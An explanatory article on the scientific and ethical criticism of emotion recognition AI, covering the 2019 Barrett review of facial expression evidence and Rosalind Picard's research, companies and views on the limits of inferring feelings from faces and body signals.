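# Criticism of emotion recognition AI and Rosalind Picard's position on it

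## Emotion recognition, affective computing and Picard's companies

Emotion recognition AI is software that assigns a person an emotional state based on their face, voice, writing or body signals. Advertisers use it to test how viewers react to a commercial, and carmakers use it to monitor drivers and passengers. Recruiters have tried it too. The book *Reading Faces* (2025) describes a firm, VCV, that in 2019 offered employers assessments of job candidates' nervousness and mood based on recorded video answers.

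Much of the research behind such products goes back to Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She founded the field of affective computing in the 1990s and later co-founded Affectiva, a company that sells software for reading faces.

Three works shaped the criticism of emotion recognition AI. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether a face reveals an emotion. That year the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, called for a ban on using the technology in important decisions about people. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, extended the argument in her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. Picard's statements are not simply opposed to theirs, in large part because of what the software computes.

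### How a face becomes a label

An emotion recognition system might analyze video from an ordinary webcam. It finds the face in each frame, discards the rest of the picture, and estimates which facial muscles have moved and how strongly. It then converts that pattern of movement into an emotion label, usually with a score. For example, a frame might score 0.8 for happiness and 0.1 for surprise.

Both the emotion words and the method of measuring facial muscles owe a great deal to the psychologist Paul Ekman. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces how Ekman's work came to suit machine learning so well. In a 1969 study, Ekman and colleagues chose, from some 3,000 photographs of posed faces, those they thought showed a single emotion. They then asked people in several countries to match each face to one of six labels: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, or disgust (which they grouped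 with contempt). People in the United States, Brazil and Japan mostly chose the label the researchers had in mind. People in Papua New Guinea did so less often, which the researchers attributed to language barriers and an unfamiliar task. Ekman took the results as support for what is now called basic emotion theory, the view that some emotions have typical expressions shared across cultures. Other psychologists have disputed that interpretation ever since.

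The experiment's input is a photograph, and its output is one word from a short list. A machine-learning classifier has the same format, so engineers could take over the task almost unchanged.

The muscle measurements come from the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed by the end of the 1970s. It breaks facial movement into 44 units, such as raising the lip corners or lowering the brows, each tied to particular muscles. A trained coder goes through a video frame by frame and records which units appear, without noting any emotion. Separate dictionaries, which came later, match combinations of units to emotional states. Someone using a dictionary can therefore wrongly conclude that a person was angry even if the coder correctly recorded that the person's brows went down.

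Coding facial behaviour by hand was slow. In a 1992 report to the US National Science Foundation, which Campolo treats as the moment the two fields joined, Ekman estimated that one minute of facial behaviour took an hour to measure, and that a coder first needed about 100 hours of training. The report proposed that neural networks could take over, and illustrated how with a toy example. A face photograph of 30 by 30 pixels becomes a list of 900 brightness values. The network multiplies and adds these values using adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce an output, such as 0 for "female" or 1 for "male". The weights start random, so the first answers are worthless. The training procedure compares each answer with the correct one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After many rounds the error stops falling, and the researchers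 test the network on faces they had held back. The procedure is the same when the outputs are muscle units or emotion words.

Many later systems rely less on explicit muscle measurement. Communications of the ACM quoted Javier Movellan, a co-founder of the emotion recognition company Emotient, as saying "we don't know!" about whether its software looks for wrinkles. The company gave the network a lot of data and let it find its own cues. Affectiva's networks also classify expressions from the pixels of the face, according to *Affectiva Emotion Sensing AI CES 2026* (2025), a brochure from Smart Eye, the Swedish company that now owns Affectiva. However, the brochure still presents facial coding as the foundation.

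Either design requires someone to supply the correct answers for training. No instrument can measure a stranger's emotion from a photograph, so developers usually have people look at the face and label it. If such a system scores 90% on a test, it has agreed with the human labellers on nine faces out of ten, but nobody has checked what the people in the pictures felt.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

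Because of that gap, felt, expressed and perceived emotion need to be distinguished. Felt emotion is what a person experiences. Expressed emotion is what the person shows, deliberately or not. Perceived emotion is what an observer takes the person to feel. The three often agree, but people can express an emotion they don't feel, as when an actor shows grief. Observers can also perceive an emotion that wasn't expressed, as when a tired colleague's neutral face strikes them as annoyed.

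Picard met a more serious case in her own research with autistic children. She told Heather Thorstensen in Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014) that some of them looked calm, even withdrawn, and adults concluded that they needed more stimulation. Sensors on the children's skin showed that their heart rate and other signs of stress were extremely high, and that they needed to be left alone. A high heart rate is not a feeling either, and it can have many causes. But the adults had plainly misread the children, and software trained on the adults' labels would have repeated the mistake.

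A label from a typical facial system therefore records perceived emotion. More exactly, it is a prediction of what the annotators would have said about this image. In symbols, training gives an estimate of P(annotator says "angry" | image), while a claim about the person requires P(person is angry | image). The two quantities are equal only if annotators' judgments track feelings, and whether they do is an empirical matter that more training data of the same kind cannot settle. (There are exceptions. If the training faces belong to actors, the label may record the emotion someone told them to show. If the people in the videos reported their own feelings, the label comes closer to felt emotion, with the usual problems of self-report.)

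In Church Times' *Rosalind Picard, academic, inventor* (2023), Picard said that Affectiva's software does not know what anyone really feels inside, and that no other person truly knows it either: "It aims to infer what a person might infer". Amazon and Microsoft have put similar warnings in their documentation. *Reading Faces* quotes the developer guide for Amazon's Rekognition, in which Amazon warns that the software judges only how a face looks, not what the person feels, and that someone with a sad face might not be sad. Microsoft described the expressions that its Face service detected as "perceived", and noted that they do not by themselves represent people's internal states.

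Smart Eye's marketing is less careful. Its brochure describes the Affectiva software as "designed to detect emotions and cognitive states from the face" and does not mention an observer. A customer who reads only the brochure would reasonably think the software measures felt emotion. By Picard's description, it imitates an onlooker's judgment, quickly and continuously. That may be enough to tell whether an audience appeared to enjoy a joke, but much less than an employer needs to judge a candidate's character.

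### Affective computing

Picard's project was always broader than reading faces, and it did not start there. In her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, she defined the field as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. Recognition falls under the first part of that definition. It also covers a voice assistant that avoids sounding cheerful when a customer is upset and a program that helps people rethink their negative thoughts, with or without a camera. She argued in the book that computers would need "the ability to recognize and express emotions" to be genuinely intelligent and interact naturally with people. MIT Media Lab's *When AI Recognizes Emotion, with Rosalind Picard* reproduces the passage.

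On the podcast ACM ByteCast (2024), Picard recalled that she chose the name "affective computing" partly to avoid the word "emotion", which she thought would ruin her career. The word "affective" also proved useful because affect covers states such as interest, boredom, motivation and frustration, which were missing from emotion theorists' lists when she started. Designers often care about these states. For example, software that teaches algebra has much more use for detecting a student's confusion than disgust. *Reading Faces* reports that Rana el Kaliouby, Picard's co-founder at Affectiva, has likewise argued that Ekman's six emotions are far too few for this kind of technology.

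For Picard's first measurements, in the early 1990s, she and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab attached whatever sensors would stick to their bodies and walked around wearing some 50 pounds of computing equipment that recorded heart rate, muscle tension and skin conductance. Skin conductance is how easily a tiny electric current passes across the skin. It rises when people sweat, and also when they feel excitement, fear or anticipation, though they may not notice themselves sweating. The equipment also recorded their surroundings, because heart rate rises during a brisk walk as well as in response to a threat. Picard showed Thorstensen another project, a computer mouse with pressure sensors. People squeezed it harder when badly designed web forms irritated them.

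Her two companies grew out of these two lines of work: one came to concentrate on faces, the other on signals from the wrist.

### Affectiva

Picard and el Kaliouby spun Affectiva out of the Media Lab in 2009, according to the company. The Computer History Museum's *Reading Your Face* gives 2010 and adds that the lab's director had encouraged them to start a company. Affectiva's first two products were the Q Sensor, a wristband that measured skin conductance, temperature and movement, and Affdex, software that analysed facial expressions through a webcam.

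Picard told Thorstensen that the founders set out to build a system that could help autistic people in face-to-face conversation, not to do market research. She said that making it accurate required far more video of natural expressions than they could afford to collect in a laboratory, and that marketing customers solved this by paying for people to watch advertisements online and, if the viewers agreed, to share the recordings.

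The investors had different priorities. According to the Computer History Museum, the prospect of market research and digital advertising attracted them, and Procter & Gamble also came for the commercial applications, not the autism research. MobiHealthNews' *Affectiva releases Bluetooth-enabled emotional arousal sensor* reports that Kantar, the research arm of the advertising group WPP, co-led a second financing round of $5.7 million and took a seat on the board. This does not contradict Picard's account of the founders' motives, but it does suggest that by then she and el Kaliouby were not the only people deciding the company's purpose.

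In April 2013 Affectiva stopped taking orders for the Q Sensor to concentrate on Affdex, citing "strong and growing market demand". Comstock (2013), in *Mobile epilepsy sensors*, reported the decision the following month and wrote that Picard "appears to have split" with the company. Comstock could not reach her and inferred the split from her absence from Affectiva's team page. She therefore left sometime between 2010, when *Affective Computing* (Picard, 2010) still listed an Affectiva address for her, and May 2013.

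Comstock does not say why Picard left, and Picard gave no reason in the 2014 and 2023 interviews. One could guess from the timing that she objected to the company's dropping the sensor and turning to advertisers. But in 2014, more than a year after the apparent split, she still spoke of the advertising work as something "we" had done, and explained without complaint that companies use it to find out whether their advertisements are boring. She was describing how that work began, though, and did not discuss the decision to discontinue the Q Sensor.

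Affectiva raised $53 million in total and added a second line of business, software for car interiors. In 2021 Smart Eye, which makes systems that track drivers' eyes, bought it for $73.5 million in cash and stock, according to MIT Media Lab's *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M*. Both businesses continue in 2026. The automotive products Smart Eye announced for the CES technology show that January included driver monitoring and whole-cabin sensing. Under the Affectiva name, it sells analysis of how consumers respond to content and products, and Affectiva claims that 90 percent of the world's largest advertisers use it. In October 2024 Affectiva announced that it had renewed its partnership agreement with Kantar, the early investor, for three years.

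### Empatica

Picard's other company, Empatica, sells wearable sensors, and its best-known product came from a chance discovery. A student in her lab borrowed two wristbands over Christmas to find out what was stressing his younger brother, who was autistic and did not speak. In the data, Picard found a moment when the signal from one wrist was so large and the other so small that she assumed the sensors had broken. She phoned the student, who checked his diary and found that his brother had had a major epileptic seizure about 20 minutes after that moment.

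This looked like a way to predict seizures, and Comstock's article described it as one. Later studies in Boston recorded patients' brain activity alongside the wrist signals and found that the skin usually responded when the seizure started, not 20 minutes earlier. Picard concluded that the diary's times were probably wrong. She still had a good seizure detector, which is valuable because an alert can bring someone to help a person who may stop breathing.

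By October 2014 Picard was Empatica's chief scientist, and the company was selling sensors to researchers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its Embrace watch for seizure monitoring in 2018, and the successor, EpiMonitor, went on sale in the United States in 2024, according to Empatica. EpiMonitor combines a wristband with a phone app that alerts caregivers to a possible convulsive seizure, and Empatica's *EpiMonitor* page lists it as cleared for ages six and up. The company also supplies wearables for clinical trials. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared an Empatica system for monitoring Parkinson's disease. Picard has a financial interest in the company as a shareholder, part-time chief scientist and board member, according to MIT Media Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The same page names her as a co-founder of Affectiva and mentions no current role there.

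Empatica's seizure-alert wristband came out of emotion research, but it detects possible seizures rather than emotions. Doctors can check its alerts against a recording of brain activity, whereas a facial system's report of anger can be checked only against other people's opinions of the same face. Criticism of face reading therefore does not apply to the wristband.

### The two questions

Critics of emotion recognition ask whether the inference is sound, for example whether anyone can reliably infer anger from a scowl. They also ask whether a company, school or government should be allowed to make such inferences about people and act on them. Campolo treats soundness as a condition for judging the uses properly, and a hiring tool that cannot detect what it claims to detect hardly needs a further argument against it. But even a perfectly accurate system could be intolerable if it monitored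 employees all day, and a crude one may be harmless in a game. Picard has connected accuracy and use from an engineer's perspective. On ACM ByteCast she said that the accuracy a device needs depends on what someone will do with its output, so a rough signal can help a child notice rising stress, while a seizure alarm has to meet a far higher standard. Barrett and her colleagues deal mainly with whether inferences from faces are sound, and AI Now and Crawford draw on doubts about this in arguing over which uses to allow.

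## The 2019 review: can an emotion be read from a face?

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed a large body of psychology experiments that bear on whether anyone can infer anger from a scowl. They tested what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial configuration, from which an observer can read the emotion. A facial configuration is a set of muscle movements, such as a scowl, described without saying what it means.

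The five reviewers included Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist, and Aleix Martinez, an engineer who works on software that detects facial movements. They listed some of their own earlier papers among those that had assumed the common view. They also named Affectiva and Microsoft as companies that claimed to detect emotions automatically. Microsoft was then telling customers on its website that emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

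### Reasoning from a scowl to anger

Inferring from a smile that a person is happy means reasoning from an effect back to a possible cause, which Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. Its strength is P(happy | smile), the probability that a smiling person is happy. This is easy to confuse with P(smile | happy), the probability that a happy person smiles. The two can be very different, just as most people with a fever don't have measles even though measles usually causes a fever.

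Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for treating a scowl as a sign of anger:

- Reliability: people scowl often when they are angry.
- Specificity: people rarely scowl when they are not angry.
- Generalizability: both patterns hold across studies, situations and cultures.
- Validity: independent evidence confirms that the scowling person really is angry.

They argue that if any of these fails, scientists should describe a scowl as a scowl, not as an expression of anger. They conclude that the evidence falls short on reliability, specificity and generalizability, and that researchers almost never test validity.

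The review used benchmarks adapted from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner to assess the evidence. A rate of 70% to 90% counts as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate, and 20% to 39% as weak. Keltner is a prominent basic emotion theorist, so the critics did not invent a standard that the other side was bound to fail.

### What people's faces do

In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to evoke an emotion, such as a film clip, ask them how they feel, and record which facial muscles move. The main numbers in the review come from a statistical summary of such work by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, the expected facial configuration appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Other studies measured how closely the intensity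 of the configuration followed the intensity of the emotion. The average correlation was .31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

So people do scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do something else.

The experiments may account for some of the shortfall, since a sad film clip leaves some viewers unmoved and mild amusement may not show on the face. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying people who have good reason to feel something strongly. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues filmed judo fighters who had just won a match, looking for the "Duchenne" smile, which lifts the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips and is reputed to show genuine happiness. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all of them during a social interaction. In the second, 25 of 119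 did. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than a fighter's reported happiness did.

Adults may also hide what they feel, which is one reason to study children. Sears and colleagues had families filmed at home for four days. In situations the researchers classed as anger, such as squabbles with siblings, the children raised their voices 42% of the time and scowled 16% of the time. The researchers suggested that children use their voices more because a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

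Much less is known about specificity. Most studies do not report how often a configuration appears when the emotion is absent, and for nearly every kind of adult study of facial movement, Barrett and colleagues list specificity as "unknown". This does not show that it is low. They do cite some cases, mostly in infants, where a configuration appeared apparently without the matching emotion. When Bennett, Bendersky and Lewis restrained infants' arms, which ought to make them angry, 24% produced the supposed anger face and 54% the supposed surprise face. When a masked stranger approached, 13% produced the fear face and 37% the joy face. Infants may not be a good guide to adults, though, and these infants could not say what they felt. The gap in the adult evidence is still a serious problem for anyone selling a detector, who needs to know the rate of false alarms.

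The evidence for generalizability has an even larger gap. Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during real emotional events. The claim that facial expressions of emotion are universal rests almost entirely on how people in these societies label photographs.

### What observers see in a face

Labelling studies also matter because most emotion recognition software learns from observers' labels. They appear to support the common view. In a 2002 summary of 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people gave the expected label to faces from their own culture 72% to 93% of the time, depending on the emotion. For faces from other cultures, the range was 58% to 88%.

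However, 95% of those studies had people choose from a short list of words, as Ekman did in 1969. A short list raises agreement because people can rule out wrong answers, as in a multiple-choice test, and can learn the intended pairings as the same faces and words are repeated. They also can't answer "confused" or "in pain" if those words are not on the list. When James Carroll and James Russell paired scowling faces with stories about determination or puzzlement, people readily saw those states in the faces.

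Agreement falls when people supply their own words. Ramprakash Srinivasan and Martinez asked speakers of several languages to label faces this way. For the faces closest to the six textbook expressions, the expected word and its synonyms made up roughly a quarter to a half of the answers. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, choosing from a list that included social motives, called a scowl angry 29% of the time and chose "feels like avoiding a social interaction" 50% of the time. They also read the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the sign of fear, as a threat.

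Results from the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania, show why the common view needs evidence of specificity as well as reliability. Asked to describe faces in their own words, the Hadza called a scowling face angry 65% of the time. That rate alone would be fair support for the common view, but they often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) concluded that there was little evidence of universal emotion perception, and that people interpret faces using emotion knowledge they learn from their culture.

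None of these labelling studies can show that observers are right about what someone feels, because the people in the photographs were usually posing.

### The missing measure of anger

To check whether observers are right that a person is angry, a researcher needs another way to know it. Barrett and colleagues argue that no objective measure exists. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and it also rises in other emotions. Patterns of brain activity that separate anger from fear in one study have not reappeared in later ones. Researchers therefore rely on what participants report, what observers think, or their own judgment that a certain film clip is sad.

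Without a reliable way to establish what a person is feeling, the companies cannot prove that their software detects anger. The review has the same problem, because if self-reports are inaccurate, the true link between faces and feelings could be stronger than a correlation of .31 suggests. Barrett and colleagues accept that any test of the common view is only as sound as its method of determining what people feel. Their evidence therefore better supports the claim that nobody has shown the inference to work than an estimate of how often it fails.

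### Why beating chance is not enough

An experiment can show beyond doubt that people scowl more when angry and still give little help in deciding whether a particular scowling person is angry. The following numbers, invented for illustration, show why.

Suppose people scowl in 20% of their angry moments and in 4% of all other moments. Scowls are five times as common in angry moments, so a scowl is evidence of anger. Suppose also that people at an office are angry 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 moments, they scowl in 10 of the 50 angry ones and 38 of the other 950. Only 10 of the 48 scowls, or about 21%, come from anger. A system that reported anger whenever someone scowled would be wrong about four times out of five, and it would also miss 40 of the 50 angry moments.

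Change the setting to a complaints desk where people are angry half the time. Out of 1,000 moments, 500 are angry and produce 100 scowls, and the other 500 produce 20. Now a scowl means anger 83% of the time, although faces behave exactly as before. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / P(scowl)

A developer who knew how common anger was in each setting could correct for it. But Barrett and colleagues claim that context may also change how often people scowl when they are angry and when they are calm. By context they mean everything the experiment did not measure, including the situation, who else is present, the person's culture and how well they slept. Suppose the office workers are solving a difficult problem, and concentration makes them scowl in 20% of their calm moments too. A scowl is then equally common with and without anger, so seeing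 one doesn't help an observer judge whether someone is angry.

| Illustrative setting | Scowls from anger, per 1,000 moments | Other scowls, per 1,000 moments | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, anger 5% of the time | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| Complaints desk, anger 50% of the time | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Office, difficult problem, anger 5% of the time | 10 | 190 | 5% |

Context can also help. If the system knew that a particular worker scowled in only 0.5% of her calm moments, her scowl in the ordinary office would mean anger about 68% of the time. More training on strangers' faces would not teach the system how often she scowls when calm.

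A weak signal can also be more useful for groups than for individuals. If an advertiser shows two commercials to thousands of similar viewers in similar conditions, a difference in average smiling may reflect a real difference between the commercials, even though a single smile can't establish what a viewer felt. An employer judging one candidate can't average over thousands of people.

### What Barrett and colleagues told companies

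Barrett and colleagues write that technology companies are spending millions in the mistaken belief that the common view is established science, when their technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions". They say attempts to read internal states from the face alone are "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity", no matter how sophisticated the algorithm.

In 2019, software was imperfect even at detecting facial movements. It agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing images, but in a 2017 contest using less controlled pictures, accuracy fell below 83%. Better software can close that gap, but this would only improve how well it describes a scowl, not how well it identifies the emotion behind it.

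Barrett and colleagues' advice to companies and other users is mostly about how to read research. They recommend looking for false alarms and for tests in other cultures, and not settling for a result that merely beats chance. They also suggest replacing "emotion recognition" with "emotion inference", and "accuracy" with "agreement". They exempt products that don't try to infer an emotion, such as systems that detect a driver's drowsiness or animate a cartoon face to match the user's.

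They think that only a combination of many measures is likely to identify emotions with high reliability and specificity. They recommend following individuals through many situations and recording posture, gait, tone of voice, bodily signals and surroundings along with the face. They also suggest that analyzing each person separately might help, and one of the papers they cite for this was co-written by Picard.

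People often cite the review for more than Barrett and colleagues claimed. They state that they are "not suggesting that facial movements are meaningless", and they describe the face as a powerful tool for social communication. They also did not set out to judge Ekman's theory as a whole. Basic emotion theorists, for their part, allow for variation. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. The dispute is over how much variation there is and why. Basic emotion theorists hold that anger, for example, has a typical expression, which people then suppress, exaggerate or adapt to local custom. Barrett and colleagues directly challenge this part of Ekman's theory. They argue that the variation goes well beyond such adjustments, and they call the six textbook faces "Western gestures, symbols or stereotypes".

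The review also challenged majority opinion. In a survey Ekman published in 2016, 119 of the 149 emotion researchers who responded saw compelling evidence that some emotions have universal signals in the face or voice. Ekman did not ask them how much those signals vary.

### The basic emotion theorists' reply

Keltner, Alan Cowen and other basic emotion theorists have a good answer to one part of the criticism, which is that six still facial expressions were always too narrow a test. In a 2019 paper, Keltner, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Cowen described more than 20 expressions, many of which involve more than the face. People show embarrassment, for example, with a controlled smile and a head turned down and away, and sometimes by touching the face. They show shame by lowering the head and eyes. If people express emotions in such combinations, an experiment that counts only scowls will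 underestimate how much they reveal.

Barrett and colleagues answered that the evidence for the longer list has the same weaknesses. Much of it comes from people posing expressions on request, and poses match the textbook faces far better than spontaneous movements do. There is also less evidence for the longer list. A database search for research on facial expressions of the six standard emotions returned over 700 entries, while a search for a group that included love, shame and contempt returned fewer than 70.

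The idea that expression involves the whole body has support outside this dispute. In *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) describe emotional displays as coordinated movements of muscles throughout the body and call for studying them as they unfold in context. But this idea does little to defend a product that analyzes only the face. It supports building a different system that also analyzes voice, posture and gesture.

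Cowen, Keltner and colleagues then addressed the criticism of limited generalizability in a 2021 study in *Nature*. They used machine learning to label 16 kinds of facial expression in about six million videos from 144 countries, and to identify the situation in each, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. Particular expressions tended to accompany particular situations, and about 70% of that pattern was shared across 12 regions of the world. The study used far more data, from far more places, than the older photograph experiments, and its videos showed people going about their lives.

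Barrett responded in an essay that Pocket republished as *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*. She argued that the study confuses facial movements with their meaning, because its system learned from human raters who labeled the movements with emotion words. Even if "triumph" is only a name for a certain look, it is still interesting that the look appears in similar situations around the world. But the finding links faces to situations, not to feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt.

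### Actors and recorded reactions

Barrett and her colleagues also ran a test with professional actors. If scowls evolved to communicate anger, she said in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, famous actors should scowl when portraying "anger and only anger". For *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), the researchers used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of volunteers rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately reliable and specific. Another group of volunteers judged the faces, and their judgments changed when they could also read the scenario.

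Actors want the audience to understand them, so one might expect them to use the textbook faces more than other people do, which makes the variety in their faces more significant. But a skilled actor may avoid the obvious expression because it looks like bad acting. Actors portrayed fear fairly consistently, yet in an earlier version of Durán and Fernández-Dols's summary, fear was the only emotion whose expected face did not appear more often than chance. We would expect both results if the gasping face is largely a convention for showing fear to others.

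The strongest evidence for the other side comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), a study that Cowen and Keltner worked on. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched evocative videos, recorded their own faces and reported what they felt. Across 45,231 recordings, the researchers found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between emotional experiences. Because the participants reported their own feelings, the study avoids Barrett's main objection to the 2021 work. It supports the claim that faces carry more information about felt emotion than six categories can capture.

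Even so, a pattern across tens of thousands of recordings does not show how reliable a single reading is. The participants were also all watching videos in front of a camera, so their situations, which might change the meaning of a scowl, hardly varied. An employer considering such a system would still need to know how often it reports anger in people who are only tired, concentrating or in pain.

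## Picard on context and the limits of inference

Picard warned readers against overrating her own results sixteen years before Barrett's review appeared. In her 1997 book, she had argued that many computers would need to recognize human emotion, ideally as well as people do. In the 2003 paper *Affective computing: challenges*, she answered six objections to the field that Eva Hudlicka had written as devil's advocate. Two of them anticipate Barrett's review. One is that ordinary sensors can't measure much of the evidence, such as brain activity and blood chemistry, and many of the signals they can measure don't distinguish one emotion from another. The other is that people express emotion so differently that a machine is unlikely to recognize an individual's state.

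Picard did not deny the difficulty, but replied that people's ability to recognize emotion also varies with the case. Anyone can tell that a man swearing at his computer is annoyed, but it is much harder to write down the emotional state of the next person you see. People often can't put a single word to their own feelings either. She thought machines could still be useful by measuring emotion that people express clearly, without solving the whole problem.

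### Eight emotions in one person

Her main evidence was an experiment on a single person. For several weeks, Picard and her students recorded the person's muscle tension, skin conductance, pulse and breathing, mounting the four sensors the same way each day. Their software told eight emotions apart with 81% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It also separated emotions that were similar in arousal but differed in how pleasant they were, although many psychologists believed that such signals show only how aroused someone is.

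Picard cautioned that this result did not mean computers could identify emotions that well in general. Her main reason was that the software had to choose among only eight answers, like an early speech recognizer that only had to tell which of eight digits someone had spoken. Barrett and colleagues later objected to Ekman's short lists of words on similar grounds.

Picard studied one person to remove the differences between people, but she still found that the signals for one emotion could vary more from day to day than the signals for different emotions varied within a day. Her group had to develop new algorithms to handle this daily variation.

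Picard compared emotion to weather, a metaphor she took from Jerome Kagan's *The Nature of the Child*. Wind, temperature and humidity vary all the time, but people have names mainly for extreme combinations, such as a blizzard. She expected machines to recognize similarly extreme emotional states about as well as people do. She did not expect them to match human labels for the states in between, because often no label exists. By then her laboratory had largely moved on from "joy" and "anger" to more practical distinctions, such as whether someone's work with a computer was going well or running into annoying problems. She added that a computer that could hold a conversation could also just ask how things were going.

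Picard argued that an imperfect measurement of emotion, like a weather forecast, is worth having if it does significantly better than chance. That is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. But the comparison is weak because forecasters can check whether it rained, while it is sometimes hard even to say how an emotion should be described. Picard noticed this difference with speech recognition, where a listener can usually find out whether the recognizer got a word right.

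### Smiles of frustration

Picard's laboratory later produced some of the clearest evidence that a smile does not prove that someone is happy. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) compared acted frustration with real frustration.

For the acted version, the researchers asked 15 employees of a large company to describe a frustrating experience and a delightful one to a webcam, and encouraged them to show the feeling in face and voice. For the real version, they told 27 graduate students that the students were testing a web form. The form rejected the students' date format without having specified the right one, then required at least 500 characters of autobiography. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, next to a made-up claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The students then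 tried a series of picture puzzles, and the program rejected every answer. It then asked them to explain to the camera why they had been so slow. Later they watched a video of a baby laughing and told a funny story.

About 90% of the people acting frustration did not smile. About 90% of the students who were really frustrated did smile, though they reported strong frustration afterwards. The students were alone in the room, so politeness to another person cannot fully explain the smiles. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people may behave socially even toward a computer, or smile to cope with a bad situation.

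The difference made the software much less accurate. Five standard classifiers, using face and voice together, sorted the acted clips into frustration, delight and neutral with an average accuracy of 82%. On the real clips the average fell to 42%, compared with 37.5% for always answering "neutral". A company that tested its product only on actors would not have discovered this drop.

The researchers then asked whether the timing of a smile could distinguish delight from frustration. They took 34 silent clips of smiles, 20 from students struggling with the form and 14 from students watching the baby, and measured how the intensity of each smile changed from second to second. Ten people who watched the clips recognized 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. The best classifier was right 92% of the time and identified every frustrated smile. The most useful cue was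 how the intensity changed over the whole smile. For example, some students' delight built up gradually, while others began a frustrated complaint with a big social smile that soon faded.

This second result is much weaker than the first. It comes from 34 clips, and Hoque and colleagues warn that testing on one held-back clip at a time could give optimistic results. The clips showed at most 27 people, so some of the same people appeared in both training and test clips. Each emotion was also recorded during a different activity. The smiles at the baby lasted nearly twice as long on average, and the best classifier's input preserved that length. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to distinguish watching a funny video from filling in a form.

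The study therefore supports Barrett's criticism more firmly than it supports a product. Still, it shows how Picard's approach differs from Barrett's in emphasis. Barrett and colleagues concluded that scientists should describe a scowl as a scowl, while Picard and her students treated the ambiguity of a smile as a reason to measure more about it. The paper's biographical note listed Picard as Affectiva's chairman and chief scientist.

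### What a camera can detect in a neutral face

By 2019 Picard was describing the limits of face reading in stronger terms. She told the podcaster Lex Fridman that June, a month before Barrett's review came out, that we are "very limited" when we look only at the face. But she also said we can get further than most people think. An ordinary laptop or phone camera can pick up a racing heart or irregular breathing from a face that shows no expression, because the skin changes color in ways people can't see.

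She cautioned that such a camera detects bodily changes related to how activated a person is, and that researchers still know very little about how that person feels. She said thoughts and nuanced feelings remain private, even from wearables and brain imaging. A system that combines bodily changes with knowledge of someone's surroundings and tracks patterns over time can start to make "some inferences" about what the person might be feeling.

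Her example was a study of New England college students. A wristband measured their skin conductance, movement and temperature, while their phones recorded when they texted, where they went and what the weather was like there. Her group used about a week of this data to forecast the students' stress, mood and health for the next day. The forecasts were most accurate with all the data, but Picard said that using the wristband alone was still more than 80% accurate. She cautioned that the published results covered only those students.

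A forecast like this is based on what usually happens to people with similar recent patterns of sleep, movement and contact. It doesn't depend on what one expression means, and it can be useful without identifying any momentary feeling. Picard also warned that long-term patterns may show a person's stance toward something, which would interest a government that wants to know who is on its side.

### The 2021 guidelines

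Two years later, in 2021, she helped turn these cautions into advice for developers. *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, by Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, set out twelve guidelines. Seven of the nine authors worked at Microsoft, and the other two were Picard and Gretchen Greene of Harvard. Picard was willing to put her name to the text, but it doesn't show which parts she wrote.

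The paper opens with two versions of a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams, an example adapted from a 2011 article by Barrett, Batja Mesquita and Maria Gendron. Software that analyzes only her face, with its stretched mouth and wrinkled nose, is likely to report anger. Software that analyzes the wider picture, which shows her pumping her fist after a victory, is likely to report excitement. The second label may well be better, but Hernandez and colleagues write that neither system can really determine how Williams felt without asking her. Even her own answer could be misleading, since it might depend on how someone framed the question, what she remembered, or what she thought was making her heart race.

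They conclude from this that developers should not treat a prediction as the ground truth about a user's emotions. They also criticize the practice of training software only on observers' labels, and the vague language companies use to sell that software.

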